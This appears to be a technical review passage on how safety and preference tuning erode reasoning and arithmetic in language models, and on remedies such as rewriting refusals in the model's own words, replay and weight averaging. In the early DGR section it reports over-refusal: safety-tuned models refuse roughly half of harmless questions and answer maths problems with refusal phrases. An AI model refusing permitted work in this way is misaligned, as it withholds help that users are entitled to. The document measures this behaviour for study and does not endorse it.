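A refusal written by one model can differ from what another model would typically write. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, conjectured that this mismatch causes the safety tax. Their method, DGR, has the target model rewrite each example's reasoning and answer in its own words. It keeps the original text if the rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens or comments on the task instead of doing it. The target model is then trained on the resulting data with ordinary SFT.

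The researchers tested the method on s1.1-7B with the safety datasets DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT. STAR-1 contains careful reasoning based on safety policies, and R1-ACT follows a fixed three-step pattern that includes assessing harm.

| Safety data | GSM8K, original text | GSM8K, rewritten | MATH-500, original text | MATH-500, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 81.0 | – | 81.4 | – |
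| DirectRefusal | 26.6 | 71.1 | 10.2 | 65.6 |
| STAR-1 | 66.3 | 69.7 | 54.3 | 64.4 |
| R1-ACT | 35.2 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 59.0 |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss for DirectRefusal and more than half of it for R1-ACT. Safety changed little. For DirectRefusal, the average share of safe replies on three tests fell from 99.5% with the original data to 96.3% with the rewritten data, so DGR did not protect reasoning merely by teaching less safety. Even with rewriting, GSM8K scores ended about 10 to 21 points below where they started.

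In a further experiment, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the researchers increased the number of original DirectRefusal examples from 100 to 600. In another, they kept the number at 600 and increased the share of rewritten examples from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. Both experiments seem to include the same condition, 600 examples with none rewritten, but accuracy was 16.4% in the first and 29.0% in the second. Chance variation between runs may therefore be large, although the 37-point rise exceeds this 13-point difference.

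In both experiments, the models that scored higher also wrote solutions more like those of the untuned model. Xie and colleagues took this as evidence that a shift in the model's output causes the loss of accuracy. But they measured similarity on answers to MATH-500 problems, and they attributed the low word overlap to the models repeating refusal phrases from the safety data. A model that answers an algebra problem with "I should not answer this question!" will score zero for both accuracy and similarity, even if it can still solve the problem. After training on DirectRefusal, s1.1-7B answered 49.8% of a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, down from 100%. Counting refusals among the mathematics answers would show how much of the lost accuracy is due to over-caution.

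The size of the tax also varies between papers. When Xie and colleagues repeated the DirectRefusal experiment on s1.1-32B, the MATH-500 score fell from 92.6 to 74.4. Huang and colleagues had measured a fall from 91.6 to 48.8 with the same model and dataset. The absolute scores in the DGR paper may be unreliable. In that paper, the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored only 60.4 on GSM8K, while Kim and colleagues had measured 84.08 for a Qwen2.5-7B model in their BALIGN work.

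Gentler training removed the remaining loss. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the rewritten refusals with QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, its GSM8K score rose slightly, from 81.0 to 82.9, and 98.7% of its replies on the safety tests were safe. This suggests that the size of the weight change matters as well as the wording. With the original refusals, QLoRA left the model's safety scores unchanged. The training apparently didn't work, so we can't tell how much the original wording would have lowered the GSM8K score under gentle training.

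Far fewer examples might also be enough. With only ten examples from DirectRefusal, the average share of safe replies rose from 38.3% to 89.3%, but the model still refused almost half of the harmless questions.

### Short steps and unfamiliar wording

These studies suggest a common explanation: training on short or foreign-sounding answers changes how a model writes out its steps, even on problems unlike the training data. SFT minimises

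$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right],$$

where $y_t$ is the example's next token and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. As in DPO, a token with a low probability $p$ gets a stronger push, in proportion to $1-p$. A token that the model would probably have written anyway, with $p=0.8$, gets a push of 0.2. An unfamiliar one with $p=0.05$ gets 0.95. Foreign wording therefore tends to change the weights more, at least early in training.

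Position may also matter, because every DirectRefusal example puts its one-sentence thought where the working for a mathematics problem would begin. If the model learns to open with that sentence, or to stop thinking after a few words, whatever the prompt, it loses the steps it needs to solve the problem. Longer refusals would do less harm because they at least preserve the habit of reasoning before answering.

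The evidence that missing steps in training data affect a model's reasoning is fairly direct. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes experiments in which Qwen3 models were fine-tuned on chemistry answers with an empty thinking section or none at all. Qwen3-14B rapidly stopped producing valid reasoning, even though its accuracy on chemistry questions improved. Arithmetic accuracy is likely to suffer more, since Cobbe and colleagues' model did far worse on GSM8K when trained to give only final answers.

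The effect of unfamiliar wording is harder to isolate. DGR changes the wording of a refusal, but it probably lengthens it too, since the thought in DirectRefusal has only six words and a reasoning model rewrites it. The improvement is smaller with STAR-1, whose examples already contain careful reasoning, and length could explain this at least as well as wording. To separate the two, researchers could compare short and long refusals to the same prompts, some in the target model's own words and some in another model's.

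Huang and colleagues conjectured that safety data might do less damage when it is closer to a model's own output. SafeChain's reasoning came from a DeepSeek-R1 model, and after SafeChain training, a DeepSeek model lost only 1 point on GPQA, while the other two models lost 7 and 8 points. But GPQA has only 198 questions, so chance could account for these differences.

The warmth experiments partly contradict the wording explanation. GPT-4o rewrote all the replies, so the four open models were trained on wording unlike their own, yet their GSM8K scores stayed about the same. Either unfamiliar wording does little harm when the steps are preserved, or two passes of LoRA training were too light to cause harm.

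### Safety training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning largely avoids a mismatch in wording because the model learns from answers that it has just written itself. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, used this approach to make reasoning models safer. After a short SFT stage with 100 prompts, the model produces several answers to each harmful prompt, and GPT-4o grades them on four points:

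- whether the thinking assesses the safety of the request
- whether the thinking and answer are free of harmful content
- whether the thinking and answer agree
- whether the refusal offers useful advice

These rewards depend on a judge model's assessments, although the researchers call them verifiable. Only the rewards for the mathematics and coding problems they mixed in come from checking a final answer or running a program.

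The method also corrects each update. Write $g_s$ for the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ for the gradient of the reasoning loss. When the two conflict, so that $g_s\cdot g_r<0$, the method replaces $g_s$ with

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\,g_s\cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

For example, if $g_s=(3,-1)$ and $g_r=(0,2)$, the corrected gradient is $(3,0)$, which removes the part that would have undone the reasoning update. This protects reasoning only for small steps and only on the kinds of reasoning problem in the training data. Won and colleagues' orthogonal gradient descent uses a similar projection, but to keep the rejected answer from becoming more likely.

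These are the MATH-500 scores for three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models. The GRPO row gives the scores after a simpler form of reinforcement learning that rewarded only safe replies.

| Safety training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.80 | 92.80 | 94.00 |
| STAR-1 (SFT) | 78.60 | 90.40 | 88.60 |
| GRPO | 78.80 | 91.80 | 92.80 |
| SAVeR² | 77.80 | 93.06 | 93.20 |

Sun and colleagues say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The mathematics scores are consistent with this, since every change under SAVeR² is small enough to be due to chance. But plain GRPO also lost only about one point on each model. Removing the projection or the reasoning problems from SAVeR² lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score to 90.6, a drop that could also be due to chance. The results therefore support reinforcement learning on the model's own answers more clearly than they support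 the projection. Knowledge declined more in the larger models, where MMLU scores fell by 3.1 points on the 14-billion-parameter model and by 1.3 on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

Even SFT on STAR-1 did little damage in these tests. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score by 2.4 points, whereas Xie and colleagues measured a 27-point drop on s1.1-7B with the same dataset. The starting models differ, and Xie and colleagues allowed at most 5,000 tokens for the thinking and the answer, a limit that would penalise any model whose solutions became longer.

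Training a model on its own answers does not always prevent a decline in arithmetic. Meng and colleagues measured a 19-point drop on GSM8K after DPO on pairs that Llama-3-Instruct had written itself, so unfamiliar wording cannot explain the drop.

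## Mixing general capability data into training

A preference loss does not measure arithmetic unless the preference data contain sums, so training can weaken the skill without affecting the loss. Data mixing addresses this by also training the model on ordinary text, example answers or maths problems alongside the preference pairs. According to *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), Robins introduced the idea in 1995 and called it "rehearsal". Researchers now usually call it replay, and *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting.

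### Why practising old material protects it

Let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}$ be the preference loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{old}}$ the loss on the old material, for example the next-token loss on worked sums. Training with replay minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{old}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the old material. If $g_p$ and $g_o$ are the gradients of the two losses and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small update changes the old loss by about

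$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{old}}\approx-\eta\left(g_o\cdot g_p+\lambda\|g_o\|^2\right).$$

The second term always lowers the old loss, but the first term raises it when the gradients conflict, meaning $g_o\cdot g_p<0$. The old loss does not rise if $\lambda$ is at least $-g_o\cdot g_p/\|g_o\|^2$.

Take a model with only two weights, and let $g_p=(4,-2)$ and $g_o=(1,3)$. Both losses would improve if the first weight went down, but they pull the second weight in opposite directions. The product $g_o\cdot g_p$ is $4-6=-2$, and $\|g_o\|^2$ is 10, so the threshold for $\lambda$ is 0.2. With $\eta=0.01$, one update has these effects:

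| $\lambda$ | Combined gradient | Change in preference loss | Change in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, −2) | −0.200 | +0.020 |
| 0.2 | (4.2, −1.4) | −0.196 | 0 |
| 0.5 | (4.5, −0.5) | −0.190 | −0.030 |

At $\lambda=0.5$ the model makes 5% less progress on the preferences, and the old loss falls instead of rising. Progress on the preferences would shrink more if the two gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions.

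Replay does little at the start of tuning because a well-trained model is already close to a minimum of the loss on text it was trained on, where the replay gradient $g_o$ is nearly zero. As preference updates move the model away from that minimum, $g_o$ grows and replay pushes the weights back towards it. Replay resists only changes that raise the loss on the old text. The KL penalty, by contrast, acts only on the preference prompts.

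By the same argument, replay cannot resist a change that leaves the loss on the replayed material untouched. *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the amount of replay according to how far the loss on the replay examples has risen above the pretrained model's. The paper cautions that a rise in loss is not the same as a loss of capability, and that the method can react only to forgetting that shows up in the replay data. Suppose one token in a thousand is the result of a calculation. If the loss on those tokens rises by 2, enough to make each correct digit about seven times less likely, the average loss rises by only 0.002. Replaying general text may therefore protect arithmetic poorly even when it protects fluent writing well.

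### InstructGPT's pretraining mix

The best-known use of replay in preference tuning is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its reinforcement-learning algorithm is called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), and Ouyang and colleagues named the version with pretraining text PPO-ptx. In the notation used earlier, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

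The first term is the usual reward with its KL penalty. The second rewards the model for giving a high probability to $z$, a passage drawn at random from GPT-3's training data. The pretraining coefficient $\gamma$ has the same role as $\lambda$ above, and plain PPO sets it to zero.

For each small batch, the researchers computed the reinforcement-learning gradient and the pretraining gradient, multiplied the second by $\gamma=27.8$ and added the two. They used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model generated (about 2 million examples for 256,000 answers), which doubled the training time. With four examples per answer, the loss on pretraining text often rose during training. With 32, human ratings looked better in preliminary trials, but training took several times as long. The researchers had also mixed 10% pretraining text into the short supervised stage just before reinforcement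 learning.

These are the scores of the largest model, with 175 billion parameters. The prompts contained worked examples except in the last row.

| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC, questions in a dialogue (F1) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
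| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, no examples (F1) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer, and BLEU does something similar for translations. Mixing reduced every score drop in the table, and PPO-ptx matched or beat GPT-3 on three of the tests.

DROP, the test in the paper closest to arithmetic, requires a model to count, add or compare numbers from a passage. One example lists the percentage of a city's population in each age group and asks which group was the second largest. With worked examples in the prompt, mixing recovered about three quarters of the loss on DROP. The remaining two-point gap is probably not due to chance, since the test has 9,536 questions. InstructGPT included no dedicated arithmetic test, so it does not show whether mixing in pretraining text preserves a model's ability to multiply.

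Without examples in the prompt, mixing recovered only two of the 14 points lost. Much of that loss seems to predate reinforcement learning, because a separate model trained only on example answers scored 15.8. The loss may also reflect format more than counting, since F1 penalises a full sentence where the stored answer is a few words. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that mixing reduced the losses on all datasets, but the model with 6 billion parameters is another exception. Its score fell from 20.0 in GPT-3 to 12.3 with PPO and 10.6 with PPO-ptx.

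The researchers also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace mixing. On the model with 1.3 billion parameters, any $\gamma$ of 20 or more removed the declines on DROP and SQuADv2, with a modest drop in reward. When they set $\gamma$ to zero and raised the KL coefficient $\beta$ as far as 2.0, which is 100 times its usual value, neither score recovered fully and the reward fell significantly. The gradient argument predicts this result, because the KL penalty restrains the model on customers' prompts, most of which asked for writing or ideas, while the pretraining text restrains it on a far wider range of material.

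### What to mix in, and under which loss

Pretraining text is the broadest choice and needs no labels, but it contains little arithmetic and does not teach the model to answer questions. Demonstrations are narrower: a developer can add correct worked solutions and train on them with the ordinary SFT loss, which gives the model practice in both calculating and writing out steps. The solutions should vary. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) reports that when models learned reasoning by repeatedly seeing the same solution to each problem, their skill was fragile under later training. Showing a new correct solution each time a problem came up prevented the damage in every stage where the researchers tried it. This took eight correct solutions per problem instead of one, but no additional problems.

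A third choice is to add maths problems as preference pairs. The developer samples several solutions, checks the final numbers with a program, and pairs a right solution with a wrong one. These pairs have reliable labels and fit into an existing DPO run without new code. They can still harm the model's maths ability, though. Plain DPO on maths pairs lowered one Qwen2 model's GSM8K score by 61 points.

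Developers can also choose which loss to apply to the replayed text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) compares the next-token loss with a KL divergence measured on the replay data, which penalises any change in the model's predictions there. The KL version led to the least forgetting, and the next-token loss led to only slightly more. The experiment trained a model on general web text and then on mathematical text, so the skill at risk was general prediction, not arithmetic. When the replayed data is arithmetic, a KL term holds the model to its earlier predictions, including its mistakes, whereas the next-token loss on checked solutions can correct them.

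### When the original data are missing

Companies that release a model's weights often keep the training data to themselves, so an outside developer has nothing to replay. One way round this is to have the model write the material. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024) sets out a procedure with three steps:

1. The developer collects a few demonstrations, either from earlier instruction data or written by hand, and puts them in the prompt of the base model. The model continues with new questions and answers of the same kind. Changing the order of the demonstrations and sampling repeatedly gives varied results.
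2. A trained checkpoint of the model refines the synthetic answers.
3. The developer selects some of the resulting examples and mixes them into the next stage of training.

*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes a similar approach, which reconstructs general tuning data from the model itself and then mixes it with the new data. In the experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models*, the model's own samples were good enough to replace real pretraining data, although forgetting still depended on model size, the amount of data and the learning rate.

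Self-written material has the advantage of matching the model's own wording. When Xie and colleagues had a reasoning model rewrite safety examples in its own words, it kept much more of its mathematical ability. But self-written material can also contain arithmetic errors. If a demonstration shows the bakery problem and the model writes a similar one about 16 crates of 13 jars, it may get the product wrong, and replaying that answer would teach the error. A refining step by the same model may not catch the mistake, but a calculator would, so synthetic word problems, unlike synthetic stories, need their arithmetic checked.

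### How much to mix in

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured how forgetting depends on the amount of pretraining data mixed into fine-tuning. They trained five models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each one on 12 kinds of text, including legal opinions, emails and maths problems. They varied the amount of new text and the share of pretraining data mixed into it, from none to 5%, and measured forgetting as the rise in the loss on pretraining text. Their main finding was that a 1% share largely prevented forgetting without harming the learning of the new text.

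They summarised the runs in a formula for the loss on pretraining text after fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pt}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pt}}^0+A\,\frac{D_{\mathrm{ft}}^{\,\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)N\big)^{\alpha}}+E.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pt}}^0$ is the loss before fine-tuning, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D_{\mathrm{ft}}$ is the number of new tokens. $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately to each kind of text. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO.) Forgetting increases with the amount of new data and decreases with model size. Mixing in a share $p$ of old data reduces forgetting as much as making the model $1+Bp$ times larger.

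For fine-tuning on maths problems, the fitted values are $B=9135$ and $\alpha=0.74$. At $p=1\%$, $1+Bp$ is about 92, and the middle term shrinks to $92^{-0.74}$, or 3.5% of its size without mixing. A share of 0.1% would cut it to 18%. For Wikipedia text, which is much closer to the pretraining data, $B$ is only 287 and a 1% share cuts the term by about half, so replay is most effective when the fine-tuning data differs most from the pretraining data.

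The amounts of pretraining text are small in absolute terms. One run with $p=1\%$ reached its best point after about 600,000 tokens. But the text has to be varied. When the researchers repeated a small set of it many times, the model overfitted to that set and the protection weakened.

The 1% figure can't be assumed to hold for preference tuning. In PPO-ptx, eight of every nine examples were pretraining text, and even four of every five were often too few to keep the loss on that text from rising. Bethune and colleagues worked in a very different setting, with small models, a plain next-token loss, a learning rate well below the pretraining peak and no noisy reward. They also measured a loss averaged over web text, which would barely change if arithmetic declined.

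Other measurements from 2026 fall between these extremes. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, the researchers used replay, drawing one in 16 examples in each batch from the model's own earlier training texts. In a gentle later stage of training, this reduced the extra loss of the models that had memorised single solutions from 13.1 points to 1.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had predicted only that replay would at least halve the loss. They did not test it in harsher stages, where it might have helped less.

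*CapTrack* reports less favourable results for replay. It compares several models trained on legal material with and without general replay data, keeping the method and the total amount of training the same. The effect on forgetting was mixed and depended on the model, the ability and the training algorithm. The paper recommends tailoring the mixture to each case.

### Tülu 3, stage by stage

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) provides an unusually complete modern training recipe, with data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The project, led by the Allen Institute for AI, started from Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and trained general skills across three stages.

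The first stage was SFT on about a million examples, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The examples include sets written for competition mathematics, grade-school problems and programming. The second stage was DPO with a correction for length, on 271,409 preference pairs for the smallest model and 334,302 for the middle one. The third was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on about 10,000 prompts according to the textbook. The project released prompt sets for this stage based on GSM8K, MATH and IFEval.

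The preference mix has no dataset labelled as mathematics. Lambert and colleagues considered maths prompts written for invented personas but left them out of the final version. That version consists of UltraFeedback, real users' chats, prompts with added format constraints, and more than 116,000 pairs built on prompts from the SFT stage. Some of the reused prompts are presumably maths problems. Their preference labels came from GPT-4o, which rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, rather than from a program that checked the final number.

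The researchers also varied the preference data in ways that matter for any mixture:

- More distinct prompts improved the tuned model on several tests. Reusing the same prompts with additional pairs of answers did not, and GSM8K slipped slightly as the repetition increased.
- Prompts that the model had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than ones it had, though the best mix contained both.
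- Pairs that included an answer from the model being tuned gave a better average than pairs written entirely by other models.

For the largest model, they published scores after each stage:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| IFEval | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

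On GSM8K, the score changed by eight questions after DPO, so grade-school arithmetic neither declined nor clearly improved. The MATH score dropped 3.5 points during DPO, then rose 7.4 points in the last stage. The drop is larger than chance would explain if the team used all 5,000 test problems, and a missing answer marker is unlikely to have caused it because the scorer used flexible extraction. DPO seems to have slightly weakened performance on hard mathematics, and training on checked answers then more than reversed the loss without reducing chat quality.

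The two smaller models also finished above their scores after SFT on the full mix. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 76.2 to 87.6 on GSM8K and from 31.5 to 43.7 on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model rose from 91.1 to 93.5 on GSM8K and from 53.7 to 63.0 on MATH. These gains cover DPO and reinforcement learning together.

The order of the stages makes it hard to tell whether the mixture itself helped. Lambert and colleagues did not train a version without maths in the SFT data or without the final stage and then compare how far its arithmetic fell during DPO. Their results show that a recipe with a lot of maths data can produce a model that is good at maths, but not that mixing prevented a decline. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers have since applied the same recipe to OLMo 2 and SmolLM, two other open model families.

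### Chat and maths rewards in one run

Since 2025 some developers have combined the two kinds of reward in a single stage. Qwen3's last stage combined rewards from fixed rules, reference answers and a preference model, and SAVeR² added maths and coding problems to safety training. Neither report isolates the effect of the mixture on arithmetic.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, ran the controlled comparison that those reports lack. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. Each run used 5,000 prompts, the same algorithm, the same number of updates and no KL penalty. They varied the reward and the source of the prompts, which were MATH training problems, questions from many school and university subjects, or chat prompts from UltraFeedback. A verifier gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise,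 while a reward model scored the whole answer without seeing the correct one.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half and half, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half and half, verifier for maths | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
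| Maths first, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat first, then maths | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Surprisingly, training on chat prompts alone (third row), with a reward model that had no reference answers, raised the MATH-500 score by 7.6 points, almost as much as training on maths problems did. The same training raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score from 68.4 to 81.0. Chat training therefore caused no decline in mathematics for the mixture to prevent. The differences among the trained models on MATH-500 are mostly small enough to be due to chance, since a test of 500 problems has a standard error of nearly two points. On AIME, the runs with a verifier did a little better than chat training alone.

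Changing the reward mid-run also creates a problem of scale. A verifier's rewards lie between 0 and 1, while a reward model's may be much larger and would then dominate the updates. Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 in the runs that combined the two. The right divisor depends on the reward model, and they did not report trying other values.

The models in the last two rows each had a second full stage of training, so they can't be compared fairly with the rest, but they are useful as a test of forgetting. The MATH-500 score rose from 79.8 to 83.2 when chat training followed maths training. When maths training followed chat training, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 61.2 to 52.2, while Arena-Hard was unchanged.

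These results do not contradict the declines measured on Llama and Mistral, because Yin and colleagues started from pretrained models that had not yet learned to answer questions reliably. Almost any sensible training will improve such a model's scores. Llama-3-Instruct had already been through that stage, so its scores had more room to fall. Yin and colleagues also trained the model on its own fresh answers rather than a fixed set of pairs. Training on chat can still do harm. In one of their two SFT baselines, three passes through 5,000 UltraChat conversations lowered the MATH-500 score from 71.6 to 46.2. In the other, SFT on 5,000 worked maths solutions lowered it to 65.8, so adding correct solutions to the training set does not by itself guarantee a better score.

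### A budget for 60,000 preference pairs

Suppose a developer has 60,000 chat pairs, about the size of UltraFeedback, and wants maths to make up 10% of the training data. The developer can either add maths data to the chat pairs or replace some of the chat pairs with it.

| | Added | Substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Chat pairs | 60,000 | 54,000 |
| Maths pairs | 6,667 | 6,000 |
| Total | 66,667 | 60,000 |
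| Updates per pass, in batches of 128 | 521 | 469 |

Either way, an average batch has about 13 maths pairs. But the share of the text that is maths also depends on the length of the answers. If chat answers average 300 tokens and maths solutions 120, maths makes up only 4.3% of the answer tokens.

The 7,500 training problems of GSM8K could supply most of the pairs. If the model solves a problem with probability 0.7, eight attempts will include at least one right and one wrong solution with probability $1-0.7^8-0.3^8$, or 94%. That would give about 7,000 usable problems from 60,000 sampled solutions. The actual number would be lower, because the model always solves some problems and never solves others. A problem with a success rate of 99% yields a pair only about 8% of the time, so problems that are harder for the model would be overrepresented in the pairs.

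Demonstrations would avoid the risks of DPO on maths pairs, but their share of the batch does not by itself determine their weight in training. At the start of training with $\beta=0.1$, DPO multiplies the gradient of each chosen answer by $0.1\times0.5=0.05$. The SFT loss, summed over the tokens of a solution, multiplies its gradient by 1. In a batch with 10% maths demonstrations, the demonstrations have a total weight of $0.1\times1=0.1$ and the chosen chat answers $0.9\times0.05=0.045$, so the demonstrations have more than two thirds of the weight. If the training program instead averages the SFT loss over the 120 tokens of each solution, they have less than 2%. The calculation is crude because it ignores the rejected answers and the size of the gradients themselves, but it shows why Ouyang and colleagues had to search for a value of $\gamma$ as well as a ratio of examples.

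To test whether the mixture worked, the developer would need at least three runs: the 60,000 chat pairs alone, the same pairs with 6,667 maths examples, and the same pairs with 6,667 more chat pairs. The third run shows how much of any difference comes simply from having more data. The test should include maths problems that were not used to choose the mixture. Lambert and colleagues set aside the DeepMind Mathematics collection for this purpose.

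### Reasoning or the format of the test

A higher GSM8K score after mixing could mean that the model has kept its arithmetic ability, or only that it has learned to end its solutions in the format the scorer accepts. The risk of confusing the two is greatest when the replayed data come from the benchmark's own training set. Gao and colleagues suggested adding maths data to repair the damage from Selective DPO, but their tuned Mistral often reached the right number and gave it in the wrong format. Training on a few thousand GSM8K solutions with the answer marker might have raised its score without improving its multiplication.

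InstructGPT's pretraining text could not have taught the format of any particular test in this way, but it may have helped with format more generally. Ordinary text gives a model practice in continuing patterns, which a prompt with worked examples requires. That would explain why mixing recovered most of the loss on DROP when the prompt contained examples and little of it otherwise. But pattern-following can't be the whole explanation, because on SQuADv2 mixing also recovered most of the loss when the prompt had no examples, raising the score from 43.7 to 59.9, compared with GPT-3's 64.3.

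Yin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether the gains come from better formatting or better reasoning. They sorted wrong answers on MATH-500 into format errors, where the reasoning was sound but the answer was badly formatted, and reasoning errors. In the untrained model, 1.8% of all answers had format errors and 26.6% had reasoning errors. These rates fell to 0.8% and 20.0% after chat training with the reward model, and to 0.6% and 19.6% after maths training with the verifier. Most of the improvement therefore came from better reasoning. The trained models also solved more AIME problems when given up to 32 attempts at each, which better formatting alone would be unlikely to achieve. However, the analysis covers only four runs with one kind of prompt, and none of the mixtures.

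Replaying one subject can also improve skills in another. Training on maths problems with a verifier raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5 to 82.9, although the prompts contained almost no programming. Chat training raised it by a similar amount, 23.8 points, which suggests that both kinds of training brought out an ability the pretrained model already had. These gains are weaker evidence that replaying maths would protect programming ability in a model that had started to lose it, and the mixed results in *CapTrack* are a reason for doubt.

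### The cost in preference scores

In InstructGPT, mixing in pretraining text had no large effect on which answers people preferred, although PPO-ptx did slightly worse than PPO at larger sizes on one set of prompts. Mixing also weakened some of the other benefits of tuning. On TruthfulQA, the smallest GPT-3 model gave true answers 31% of the time, compared with 55% after PPO and 30% after PPO-ptx. The largest model kept nearly all of its improvement, with 76% after PPO and 71% after PPO-ptx. The pretraining text contains the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about, so training on it also reinforces them. Ouyang and colleagues suggested filtering the text before mixing it in.

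Chat performance fell more in the experiments of Yin and colleagues. When maths prompts replaced half the chat prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 61.2 to 54.0 with the reward model scoring both halves, and to 46.5 with the verifier scoring the maths. Arena-Hard fell by only about three points in either case. Some of the decline probably comes from removing chat prompts rather than from adding maths. With 3,000 chat prompts alone, the win rate was 46.4, though that run also had only half as many updates. A run that added maths prompts to all 5,000 chat prompts would have separated the two effects.

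*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) shows the same trade-off on a smaller scale, with training on a new task instead of preferences. Replay replaced 59 training examples in each run. With randomly chosen replay, the model improved by 0.98 points on the new task and lost 5.0% of the answers it had previously got right on held-out tests. With replay it generated itself, the model lost 3.5% of those answers but improved by only 0.49 points.

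Mixing in general data can sometimes help a model learn the new material. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* cites work by Kotha and Liang in which replaying general pretraining data let a model learn its target task from as little as half the data. Bethune and colleagues found that when new data were scarce, a little pretraining text could improve the loss on the new material by delaying overfitting, but too much left the model with too little practice on that material. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that introducing some of the target data earlier in training significantly reduced forgetting, as replay did. For a chat model, the equivalent would be including some preference-style conversations in an earlier stage, so that the final stage has less to change.

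## Other remedies compared with data mixing

Data mixing requires suitable old data and extra computation. Other remedies change the weights after training, restrict how far they can move during training, or change where the training answers come from. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested many of these, along with replay, a form of data mixing, on a single model. Averaging the weights from before and after preference tuning gave the best trade-off between reward and retained skills, but they did not include a dedicated arithmetic test.

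### One model, many remedies

Lin and colleagues worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, which has 3 billion parameters and public pretraining data. They fine-tuned it on ShareGPT conversations, then used rejection sampling to make it more helpful and harmless. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and they trained it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Accuracy on common-sense questions rose at first, then fell.

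The researchers tried these remedies:

- stopping after two, four, six or eight rounds
- penalising changes to the weights
- training low-rank adapters (LoRA) instead of all the weights
- penalising differences between the tuned and original models' output probabilities
- keeping a moving average of the weights during training
- averaging the original and tuned weights once, after training.

All the remedies reduced the alignment tax, but they also reduced the reward, so the researchers ran each one at several strengths and compared test scores at similar levels of reward. Averaging after training beat nearly all the others. The researchers did not test a lower learning rate, although halving it almost eliminated SimPO's damage to Llama 3 in experiments by Meng and colleagues.

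Lin and colleagues tested replay separately, using up to four times as much pretraining text as preference data. Even with the most replayed text, it did worse on common sense and translation than averaging did. They suspected that the replayed text covered too few of the model's abilities. By their figures, the largest amount was 1.6 billion tokens, compared with 400 million tokens of preference data, and was about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens used in pretraining.

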